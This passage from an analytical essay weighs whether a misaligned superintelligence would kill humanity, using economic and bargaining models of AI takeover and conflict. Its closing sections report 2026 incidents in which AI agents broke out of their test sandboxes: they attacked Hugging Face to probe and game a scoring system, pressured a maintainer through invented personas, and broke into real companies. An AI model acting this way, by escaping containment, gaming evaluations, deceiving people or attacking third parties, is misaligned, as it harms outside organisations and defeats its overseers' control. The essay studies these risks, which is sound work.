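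An AI that profited from human labor would have a reason to keep pollution low enough for people to work. People might prefer less pollution than that, but this level would at least keep them alive. An AI that relied on its own machines would lose no revenue when people fell ill, so it would not have this reason to filter the smoke or limit the waste heat.

Thompson's conclusion briefly considers such a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal from people but might still do them great harm. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, following the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the victims of pollution can sometimes pay the polluter to reduce it. The greater the harm, he says, the stronger people's incentive to find a way to pay.

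However strong their incentive to trade, people would need to own something that the AI wanted and couldn't take or make using fewer resources than the trade would require. They would also have to offer a lot by human standards, since on Ord's figures even a year's delay would put about three galaxies out of the AI's reach.

### Outbidding people for farmland

In the next scenario, the machines pay for what they use instead of stealing it. The scenario comes from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which sorts the ways AI might kill everyone by who, if anyone, intends it. Critch and Tsimerman give this scenario as their example of a case that nobody intends, and they present it as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast.

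The scenario begins with language models handling business correspondence. From 2027, humanoid robots become common as assistants, and many people come to see them as friends. Some countries give robots legal rights and later let them run for office. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do nearly all the work. They become the main producers and consumers, and the stock market rises and falls with industries in which robots serve other robots.

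Then, in one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment becomes more profitable than growing food. Food runs short, and fewer people can afford it. Pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines rises in some places. People protest, but they have little money and the robots outnumber them. Within a few years after farming ends, most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy.

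The machines kill some violent protesters as pests, which doesn't quite fit the label "unintentional". Those killings are deliberate and count as removal harm. The starvation is a side-effect harm, because the land would be just as useful to the machines if nobody had ever depended on it.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, consider an economy in which machines can do any human job. If equipment and buildings multiply as fast as the machine workers, human wages need not fall, even though people earn a shrinking share of total income. But the supply of land is fixed, so as machines multiply and competition for land grows, real wages fall and the gains go to landowners.

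Suppose land earns 30 per cent of income and workers, human or machine, earn the rest. In a standard model of production, if machines multiply the supply of labour by 100, the wage falls by a factor of 100^0.3, to about a quarter of what it was, and the rent on each plot rises by a factor of 100^0.7, or about 25. Someone who lives on wages would then have to work 100 times as long to rent the same field.

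The Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports Korinek's concern that superintelligent machines, or enhanced humans, could command a growing share of the economy's scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence. He treats people and intelligent machines as two kinds of entity that both need resources to keep going.

But if the machines respect property, people who own land are in a much better position than Critch and Tsimerman's scenario suggests. Someone with enough land to live on can keep farming it, or rent it out if the rent buys more food than the land would grow. People without land would starve, but governments could help them by taxing rents, as Korinek and Stiglitz propose. Such a tax doesn't reduce the supply of land, because nobody can make less of it or move it abroad. If a plot brought in 100 units of rent and food for one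 person cost 10, a 10 per cent tax on each plot's rent would feed one person.

So the deaths in this scenario come from a failure of politics as well as from the market. Somebody has to pass and collect the tax, and by then people are a minority of the voters. Critch and Tsimerman connect their work to gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues discussed in 2025 as the risk that humanity might slowly lose control of large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. Unlike an AI takeover in the usual sense, this could happen without any moment at which machines seize power.

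In Thompson's account of taxation, the dominant AI looks after people because it lives off what they produce. Governments have had similar reasons to keep their citizens healthy and educated, since they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines filled all three roles, a government could neglect its citizens without becoming poorer or weaker. Some governments would still look after people out of principle or because voters insisted, but they would be competing with governments that had turned their farmland over to machines.

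Less trade between countries could also endanger people. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, automation makes countries self-sufficient, so they see one another as expendable and prepare for war. Their drones follow fixed rules about when to retaliate, and a series of small border incidents grows into a war that kills almost everyone.

Property rights would protect a landowner only as long as courts and police enforced them. If AIs ran the courts and police, and the land were worth ten times as much to them as to its owner, people would need another way to keep it, such as force or a legal system that the AIs relied on.

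## What happens when humans or rival AIs can resist

The argument about resources assumes, in premise 3, that humans can't stop the AI from taking the matter and energy it wants. But people would presumably defend the farms and power stations that keep them alive, and other AIs might want the same sunlight. An AI that expected heavy losses from a fight might settle for less than everything. Political scientists have studied similar choices that states face, and their models help show when a settlement is possible and why it might collapse.

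### A bargain that both sides prefer

War wastes things that both sides want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, therefore asks why two rational states would ever fight when they could instead agree to the likely result and avoid the waste.

In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30.

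More generally, suppose that side A would win a fight against side B with probability p. Let a and b be what the fight would cost A and B, as shares of what is at stake. A fight is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both sides prefer a deal if A's share, x, lies in this range:

p − a < x < p + b

The range is a + b wide, so there is always some deal that both sides prefer if fighting is costly.

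Suppose an AI would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war against humanity, and would lose the equivalent of 5 per cent of the resources at stake by fighting. It should accept any share above 85 per cent, which leaves humans up to 15 per cent. If humans would lose the same amount by fighting, they should accept anything above 5 per cent. An AI that could make a final offer would probably give them little more than that.

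Even 5 per cent is far more than people need, since 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output is about 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI would give up at most (1 − p) + a of its resources to avoid a fight, where 1 − p is its chance of losing and a is the share of resources that fighting would consume. Leaving the Earth its sunlight and starting a year late would together take about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a patient AI's resources. Such an AI should therefore spare the Earth if a war carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of defeat and sparing people removed that danger. The argument that an indifferent AI would kill people applies to this AI only if premise 3 is almost exactly true.

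Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble, but some AIs would. If an AI's only goal was to capture at least 90 per cent of the Sun's light, a guaranteed 85 per cent would be worthless to it, and it would rather fight for a chance at the rest. Fearon also assumes that the sides can divide what they are fighting over, which can be difficult when two princes want the same throne but is easy with sunlight.

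### Why the bargain might not hold

Two sides may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both because each knows something the other doesn't. If both people in Fearon's example were certain of winning, each would value a fight at $80, and no split of the $100 could satisfy them both. They could try to correct each other's mistakes, but each would have a reason to bluff.

Before war broke out in 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because its leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but explaining the plan might have ruined it. An AI could face the same problem if it found a flaw in the software that controls the power grid. Demonstrating the flaw would prove that the AI was dangerous, but engineers would then fix the flaw. If the AI kept quiet, people might offer it too little to avoid a conflict.

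Fearon's other main explanation is that the sides can't trust each other to keep a deal. States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, and neither would humans and a superintelligence. He compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can safely turn around.

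The problem is worst when whoever strikes first has a large advantage. Suppose an AI would have a 90 per cent chance of winning all the resources if it attacked first but only a 30 per cent chance if humans did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5 per cent of the resources by fighting. The AI would then expect to gain from a surprise attack unless it could get at least 90 − 5 = 85 per cent of the resources without fighting. Humans would have a 70 per cent chance of winning if they attacked first, so they would need at least 70 − 5 = 65 per cent. These shares add up to 150 per cent, so no division of the resources would keep both sides from attacking.

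Fearon doubts that states often face such an extreme case. European leaders in July 1914 thought that striking first was a great advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. The advantage of striking first might be greater in a conflict with an AI. If the AI ran in one data centre and suspected nothing, people could switch it off within minutes, but if it had already spread, they might never find all its copies.

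A deal can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Suppose an AI has a 0.3 probability of winning a fight with humans this year and a 0.9 probability in every later year. If control of everything for one year is worth 1 unit, and each year is worth 5 per cent less than the one before, control of everything forever is worth 20 units. If each side loses 1 unit by fighting, humans can expect 0.7 × 20 − 1 = 13 units from fighting now, and the AI can expect 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5.

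Both sides would prefer a permanent agreement that gave humans 70 per cent of everything, worth 14 units to humans and 6 to the AI. But next year, fighting would be worth only 1 unit to humans, so the AI could demand 95 per cent and humans could do no better than accept. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, they would get only about 2 units in total. Humans therefore do better to fight now, although both sides understand the situation perfectly and neither wants a war.

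German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in several situations, including when striking first is an advantage. A rapidly improving AI might change the balance in months, rather than the years that Russia's growth took. An AI that expected people to attack while it was weak would also have a reason to hide its progress, which would make it harder for people to trust any AI.

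A rising power can sometimes avoid war by giving away part of its new strength. An AI might, for example, leave the power stations under human control so that people could enforce a deal with it later. This would work only while the AI couldn't seize the stations or build its own.

Concessions by the weaker side may make matters worse. In 1939, the Soviet Union asked Finland for some small islands that Stalin thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Computers and factories could give an AI similar leverage. With a few more data centres, it might design weapons or improve itself, then ask for the rest. Fearon thinks this leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would abruptly change the odds of winning. If people could hand over one computer at a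 time, both sides could keep adjusting the deal as the balance of power changed.

An AI might be able to make promises that states can't, by changing its own goals and letting people inspect the result. But *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains that nobody can yet predict how a large language model will behave by inspecting it. Until people can check such a change, they have little reason to trust the promise.

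### Property and contracts for AIs

The law might make some of these promises easier to keep. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. It mainly concerns AIs that are roughly as capable as humans, which would have some chance of defeating humanity but couldn't be sure of winning.

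At present, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company gains by switching it off and replacing it with a better one. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and the police or the army would probably support the company. Outsiders would face most of the danger from that conflict, so the company has too little reason to avoid it.

Salib and Goldstein also expect any attack to be extreme. An AI that killed only the chief executive who wanted to shut it down would face reprisals from everyone else, so it would do better to leave nobody able to strike back. Humans who attacked an AI would reason the same way. Salib and Goldstein represent the choice with the following payoffs, with the humans' payoff first in each pair and the AI's second.

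| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans get more by attacking whether or not the AI attacks. They get 1,000 instead of nothing if it does, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. The same is true for the AI, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

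Legal penalties would not deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be switched off would help much, since the AI would have little reason to expect people to keep respecting it. A contract not to attack each other would be no better, because if the AI broke it by destroying humanity, no court would be left to enforce it.

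But courts could enforce smaller contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. If each trade brought each side 3 units, after 1,667 trades each would have 5,001, slightly more than it could gain from a successful surprise attack. Killing the other side would end the trade, so both would have a reason to keep the peace.

This is a sensible way to give both sides something to lose, but it doesn't remove the fear of a first strike. If humans are going to attack, the AI still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Suppose trade would eventually be worth 10,000 to each side, and both decide at the start whether to attack. If the AI thinks there is a probability q that humans will be peaceful, trading is worth 10,000q. Attacking is worth 5,000 if humans are peaceful and 1,000 if they attack, which averages to 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). The AI should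 trade if q is above one in six. If trade were worth only 6,000, it would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that humans will be peaceful.

The model's payoff for a successful attack is also questionable. In the model, trade produces value indefinitely, while an attack brings in 5,000 once. But an AI that had defeated humanity could use what it seized to produce more. If its own machines earned it 4 units in the time that a trade would have earned it 3, trade would never catch up. Thompson's models of AIs that tax people have the same weakness, because people are safe only until machines can replace them.

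Paying AIs with computing power is also risky because it could make them better at fighting. A million small contracts could shift the balance of power as much as one large concession, though more slowly, so people would have time to notice and stop trading. But people might not want to stop if each contract was profitable, and the courts would protect them only while the AIs still needed to obey court rulings.

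Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights would not prevent every conflict, and they also consider imposing legal duties on AIs. They acknowledge that an AI strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. Contracts would do little to restrain such an AI. Their proposal is therefore most useful before anyone builds a superintelligence with an overwhelming lead, when it might give less powerful AIs a reason not to help one take over.

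### Humans as a threat

Being able to resist can also put people in danger. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humans who had already built one superintelligence might build another, which could compete with the first for everything it wanted. A few engineers with a data centre might therefore be a far greater threat to the AI than an army. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people and use them for materials than to watch them all closely enough to catch every secret attempt to build a rival.

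One commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person without using much more power than people's bodies do. If the guards used ten times as much power as the people they guarded, guarding eight billion people would take 8 terawatts. That is about a fiftieth of a trillionth of the Sun's output, which would be negligible for an AI with a Dyson swarm, but it is 40 per cent of the power humanity uses now. An AI that had only just taken control of the Earth might not be able to spare that much, and might not yet have the guards.

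So Soares's argument, like the case for removal harm in general, is strongest early on. Christiano similarly thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict. Under the argument about resources, by contrast, the danger to people grows as the AI becomes more capable.

The threat of building a rival superintelligence is also a poor deterrent. A country with nuclear weapons can promise to fire them only if someone attacks it. People could promise not to build another superintelligence if the first AI left them alone, but they would still have good reasons to build one, and one small group could break the promise for everybody.

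### Rival AIs in a hurry

If an AI takeover does kill billions of people, Christiano doesn't think that simple indifference is the most likely cause. He gives four possible causes:

- **Conflict between powerful AIs.** They might have to grow quickly or seize resources from people in order to win. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
- **Killing during the takeover.** A weak AI might carry out threats to make people give in, or might be unable to make them harmless without killing them. He regards this as much the same problem, since in both cases the AI is fighting opponents who could defeat it.
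- **Unusual preferences.** An AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, be too impatient to delay its expansion, or dislike humans.
- **Complete indifference.** He thinks it is possible that an AI would kill people incidentally while taking resources, but less likely than any of the other three.

He puts conflict first because a delay matters much more to an AI with rivals. A lone AI that starts a month late loses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the universe it could have reached. Suppose instead that two equally strong AIs are racing to claim the solar system, and their industries double every year. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its industry will be about 94 per cent as large as its rival's. If they divide the resources in proportion to the size of their industries, its share falls from 50 per cent to about 48.6 per cent. That loss is more than 800 million times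 the loss to a lone AI, and it could be larger if the stronger side went on to win everything.

Even if both AIs would rather keep the Earth habitable, each might let it overheat for fear that the other would do so first. People would die as a side effect of the race, whether or not they tried to resist.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. He and Christiano disagree about how fast AI will advance and how hard it is to catch up. If Soares is right, the winner would soon have no reason to hurry except its own impatience. If Christiano is right, the AIs may be too busy competing to think much about sparing people, even though they would give up very little by doing so.

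Fearon's model applies to AIs too, since they would also lose by fighting each other. They might be better than states at avoiding war, for instance by running on shared hardware that neither could secretly control. But cooperation among AIs could also hurt people. AIs that can trust one another could agree to slow down and protect the Earth, or to take it from humans and divide it peacefully. People may be hoping for AIs that compete enough to keep them from joining forces against humans, but not so much that they ruin the planet.

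### Whether people would die without a fight

Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die if misaligned AIs take over. Levin thinks a death toll in that middle range is unlikely. He expects an AI to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone.

Levin doubts that large numbers of people would die incidentally, mainly because they would fight back rather than wait while industry boiled the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive lead, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For the deaths to be incidental, the AI would have to make humanity powerless almost at once. It would also have to care about people just enough to avoid exterminating them, but too little to mind killing billions as a side effect. Levin thinks this combination is improbable.

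He also thinks that societies protect their members well until their defences fail, and then lose a great many at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds and medicine. An army may hold off an enemy that wants to massacre civilians, but if the army loses, the massacre can follow quickly. He compares this to aeroplane accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that kill someone, about half kill everyone on board.

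Levin gives these overall probabilities for the effects of superintelligence, including cases in which it never takes over:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of humanity survives in captivity | 29% |
| Between 1 and 99 per cent of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1 per cent of people die | 63% |

If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50 per cent. His figures give this result if every takeover falls into the first two rows and about half of humanity dies in the second. This leaves no probability for a takeover that kills hardly anyone. Much of the gap between the two estimates may therefore come from disagreement about whether an AI could take power without killing many people, rather than about what it would do afterwards.

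Levin is probably right that a partial disaster would be unstable, because waste heat from a growing industry would soon threaten the survivors too. The comparison with aeroplanes is weaker, because passengers share one cabin while people live all over the world. An AI might also be able to disable people's weapons and communications before they understood what was happening. They might want to fight when the oceans warmed, but they would have no means of doing so. The AI would then not need to kill them to stop them resisting, and their survival would depend on whether it had any reason to spare them.

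Levin also doubts that a misaligned AI would calculate so carefully. Today's AIs often defy people after lapsing into a confused or malicious persona, and he thinks future ones might too. Such an AI might kill everyone even at great risk to itself. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on bargaining models, though an irrational AI might also make mistakes that help people defeat it.

### Gradual change and compromise

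Other critics expect less conflict because they think AIs will become powerful gradually. For a long time, no single AI would be stronger than everyone else combined. An AI in that position would usually do better to sell its services and work within the law than to fight humans and all the other AIs.

Some critics argue that human weakness could help protect people. A billionaire has no reason to rob a poorly paid worker out of fear, because the worker doesn't threaten his fortune. If AIs were much better than people at earning money, people would pose little threat to them either, and stealing from people could weaken property rights that the AIs wanted to keep. An AI might also expect newer models to make it obsolete, which would give it a reason to support laws that protect older and less productive members of society, including humans. Societies already pay pensions to people who no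 longer work, and younger people benefit from knowing that their property will be safe when they are old.

This plausibly explains why AIs might want laws, but those laws need not protect humans. AIs could agree to respect one another's property and still take everyone else's. Defenders of the argument for conflict also reply that an AI could obey the law while it gained money and trust, then break it once nobody could punish it. One points out that weaker groups in human history have often done badly even when the stronger group was divided, particularly when the weaker groups held something valuable.

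Denying humans property rights might be risky for the AIs, since each would have to wonder whether it would be next. They would worry less the more clearly they could separate themselves from humans. If courts, banks and contracts treated both alike, taking property only from humans would disrupt the whole system, but AIs with their own institutions could abandon the human ones more easily.

Kraus also doubts that humans would be a superintelligence's only opponents. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 fighting a modern army. Kraus points out that there are already billions of people, and there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears. Many of these people and AIs might oppose a takeover by any single system. People could use cheap AIs to monitor more powerful ones, and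 could make it harder to steal an AI's code or misuse a biology laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody knows how to keep the other AIs on humanity's side, so those AIs might cooperate with the superintelligence instead. Kraus thinks keeping them loyal may be easier than they suggest, and that it need not work perfectly to prevent widespread collusion. He also questions whether there will be a sharp jump from AIs too weak to be dangerous to the first one able to kill everyone. Without such a jump, each generation of AIs could help make the next one safer.

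The number of AIs doesn't settle this dispute, because a billion copies of one system might all make the same choice, while a few systems with different goals might keep one another in check. A gradual rise in power would give people more time to build defences, but it wouldn't solve Fearon's problem of a side that keeps getting stronger. Unless people used that time to make the deal enforceable, they would only delay the point at which the AIs no longer needed it.

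### Which kinds of resistance protect people

An AI deciding whether to kill people would have to compare the danger they would pose if it left them alone with the danger they would pose if it attacked. Suppose leaving them alone gives them a 2 per cent chance of destroying it, while attacking them gives them a 10 per cent chance. If the AI gains little else by killing them, it would do better to leave them alone, but if the figures are reversed, it would do better to attack.

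Resistance protects people when it makes attacking them more dangerous for the AI without making peace more dangerous for it. Weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could damage the AI's factories might do this, because people could wait and use them only if attacked. Fearon finds that an advantage for the defender widens the range of workable deals. A secret plan to switch off every data centre at once makes peace more dangerous for the AI, because the plan works only if people act first. An AI that suspected such a plan would have a reason to act before they did.

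Most defences protect people but also give an AI some reason to fear them, and people can't choose defences only to reassure it. The ability to shut down a dangerous system has this drawback, but before a takeover it is one of the best protections people have. Having that ability while the AI is too weak to respond is much safer than threatening to use it later.

Suppose an AI's reactors are slowly overheating the Earth. If nobody can interfere, the resulting human deaths are a side effect, and a small reason to build in space instead might be enough to prevent them. The risk of sabotage could be such a reason. Moving the reactors would delay the AI's plans, but a patient AI loses so little by delay that even a small risk of lasting damage could make the move worthwhile.

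But if killing the saboteurs is easier than moving the reactors, the AI will kill them. Their deaths are then removal harm instead of side-effect harm, and may come years before the heat would have killed anyone. Moving the reactors would no longer be enough to save people, because the AI would still see those people as a threat. People are in the greatest danger when they can do enough damage to be worth killing but not enough to make killing them a serious risk for the AI.

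## Observed cases of harm without hostility

Nobody has observed how a superintelligence treats people, so the nearest evidence comes from humans, who have taken over other species' habitats for thousands of years, and from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2026, several of these agents broke into the computers of outside organisations while trying to pass a test. Most of the humans and, as far as investigators can tell, all of the agents caused harm without hostility.

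### The anthill comparison

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a well-known version of this comparison in a 2015 Reddit Q&A. He asked readers to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood a valley with an anthill in it. They probably don't hate ants, but they would flood the anthill anyway. Hawking didn't want humanity to end up in the ants' position.

The engineer in this story gains nothing from the ants' deaths. She would have built the same dam if they had never lived there, so they die as a side effect. She could have the nest moved in an afternoon, but she has no reason to.

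The comparison with ants killed by a dam illustrates harm without hatred well, but it illustrates extinction poorly. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten et al., 2022) estimates that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person. People have built tens of thousands of large dams, and ants still live almost everywhere on land. Many of the species that people have wiped out lived on a single island. Humans, like ants, live in most parts of the world, so no project in one valley could kill them all. To do that, an AI's industry would have to affect the whole planet, for example through waste heat.

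### What drives species loss

The International Union for Conservation of Nature records the threats to each species on its Red List of species at risk. *The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers* (Maxwell, Fuller and colleagues, 2016) counted the threats to 8,688 species that were threatened or close to it. Most faced several threats, so the shares of species affected by each threat add up to more than 100 per cent.

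| Threat | Share of species affected |
|---|---|
| Overexploitation (logging, hunting, fishing and collecting) | 72% |
| Agriculture | 62% |
| Urban development | 35% |
| Climate change | 19% |

People threaten many species they have no use for. Hunting, fishing and collecting affected about 2,700 species, while logging affected about 4,000. A logger uses the tree, but the woodpeckers that nested in it die as a side effect. Agriculture threatened about twice as many species as hunting, fishing and collecting did. When a farmer clears a forest to plant soybeans, he destroys the habitat of frogs that were neither useful to him nor in his way.

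Farmers also kill animals to remove a threat to their livestock. Tasmania's government paid more than 2,000 bounties for thylacines, striped marsupials the size of a large dog, because sheep farmers blamed the animals for lost sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936.

*The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022) estimates which threats do the most damage to biodiversity, which a count of threats doesn't show. It combines 163 studies, each of which compared the effects of at least two threats. Changes in the use of land and sea did the most damage worldwide, followed by direct exploitation, such as hunting, fishing and logging, and then pollution. In the oceans, however, exploitation and climate change did the most.

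The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews biodiversity research, gives the same two leading causes on land and in fresh water. It estimates that about a million species face extinction, many within decades. The two projects share several authors and much of their evidence, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The main harm differs between land and sea because people want cod for their meat but want forests for their soil and timber. The most common kind of harm depends on what the stronger side can use. Human bodies would provide an AI with very little material, so the record on land, where the main danger is habitat loss, is probably the better guide.

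### Conservation and its price

People also work to save other species. In *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021) asked specialists how likely various species would have been to die out without conservation. They concluded that conservation had prevented between 28 and 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993, and that the extinction rate would otherwise have been roughly three to four times as high. These figures rest on expert judgement, but some of the species, such as the California condor, had clearly been close to extinction.

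People who were truly indifferent to condors would not have built them a breeding centre. Human expansion therefore shows slight and uneven care, which saves some species and lets others die out, rather than true indifference.

McCarthy and colleagues estimated in 2012 that protecting the most important sites on land and reducing the risk to all threatened species would cost about $80 billion a year. That was about 0.1 per cent of the world's income, and governments and charities were spending far less than was needed. A patient AI that waited a year to spare humanity would give up about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources, a share five million times smaller. We therefore can't conclude from people's failure to spend 0.1 per cent that an agent with the same slight care for humans would refuse to give up so much less.

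Money is only part of the explanation. The people who clear a forest are rarely those who would pay to keep it, and if one country protects its forests, its competitors may sell the timber instead. Rival AIs could have the same problem, since an AI that left resources alone might lose them to another.

### Where people differ from ants

People are more dangerous to an AI than ants are to an engineer, because people might build a rival superintelligence and ants can't build a rival to us. The AI therefore has a motive to harm people to remove a threat, which the engineer lacks with ants. But people also own the factories and power stations that a young AI would need, and they can negotiate. We don't trade with ants mainly because they can't negotiate. Developers also have at least some influence over what an AI wants, whereas ants had no say in what humans would want.

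The human record also understates the danger from an AI because humans depend on the same environment as many other species. People need breathable air, liquid water and mild temperatures, so they can't change the planet very far without harming themselves. This limit protects other species even when nobody is thinking about those species. An AI's machines could work in conditions that would kill nearly every animal, so its industry wouldn't have that reason to stop.

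### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of computer security puzzles. As in the 2024 test of o1, each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it had left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents found ways to contact one another and get online.

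*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI let them examine about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

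The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical account. They also downloaded four private collections of code and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. On the way, they took control of a program run by a customer of another company, Modal.

Many of the agents had puzzles that seemed to have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 puzzles, and that these made up 93 per cent of the puzzles discussed on the board. It says that a primary reason for the attack was to look up solutions online. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any puzzle, but they believed that the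 software would also check how they had found it.

To study motives, the investigators had an AI sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords in general | 66 |
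| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to learn about the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart.

OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check that the agents anticipated, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. Bostrom's AI that keeps counting its paperclips makes the same kind of mistake. The Hugging Face agents had a small, definite goal, and some kept attacking a company for days after achieving it.

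The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or passwords in general are also evidence for instrumental convergence. Unlike o1, which went after a single flag, some of the 2026 agents stopped thinking about their own puzzles and collected whatever might be useful to the group. These agents gathered power before they knew what they would do with it, though this is still a long way from wanting all the sunlight.

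### How much the agents cared about Hugging Face

The investigation found that many agents knew the attack was outside their task and sometimes asked themselves whether it was ethical. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An earlier report by Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models didn't know they were hacking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may still be true.

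Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. A search of all the records found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

But the agents' doubts did sometimes change what they did. A few agents refused to take part. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but decided not to because of the "huge ethical risks", though it continued with the rest of the attack. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request data. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

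An agent that gave outsiders no weight would have had no reason to leave the machines running or the researcher alone, unless it feared being caught. These agents seem more likely to have given outsiders some weight, but less than they gave to passing the test. They may also have been following particular rules, such as one against deceiving people, without caring much about the people themselves, but in either case they weren't strictly indifferent.

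Some agents cared more about one another. Several took risks that would probably ruin their own chances of passing so the others could learn from the result. If AIs behaved this way after a takeover, they might cooperate well among themselves and still do little for people.

How much care the agents showed also depended on how OpenAI had set them up. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. It may therefore be too simple to use a single number for the weight an AI gives to people, since the same model can act as if that weight were high in one setting and low in another.

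### Pressure on a volunteer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found a related problem in the same month. It ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

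In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm and has found no real-world harm from any of them.

If the plan had worked, the project's users would have suffered use harm, because the plan was to run the code on their machines. The maintainer is harder to classify. The agent needed his approval, which suggests use. But he mattered to the plan because he was checking for bad code, and the plan would have gone better with nobody checking. This is probably the closest of the 2026 cases to removal harm, although the agent tried to deceive him, not hurt him.

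The challenge was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had no permitted solution. That doesn't fully explain why the agent went out of bounds, because it also did so in runs where it had what it needed to succeed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

### When the victims did not seem real

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude, the company's AI model, broke into the systems of three organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open.

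Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It realised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public library of software, hoping that the fictional company would install it. In about an hour, 15 real systems did. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's passwords to get further into its systems.
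- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

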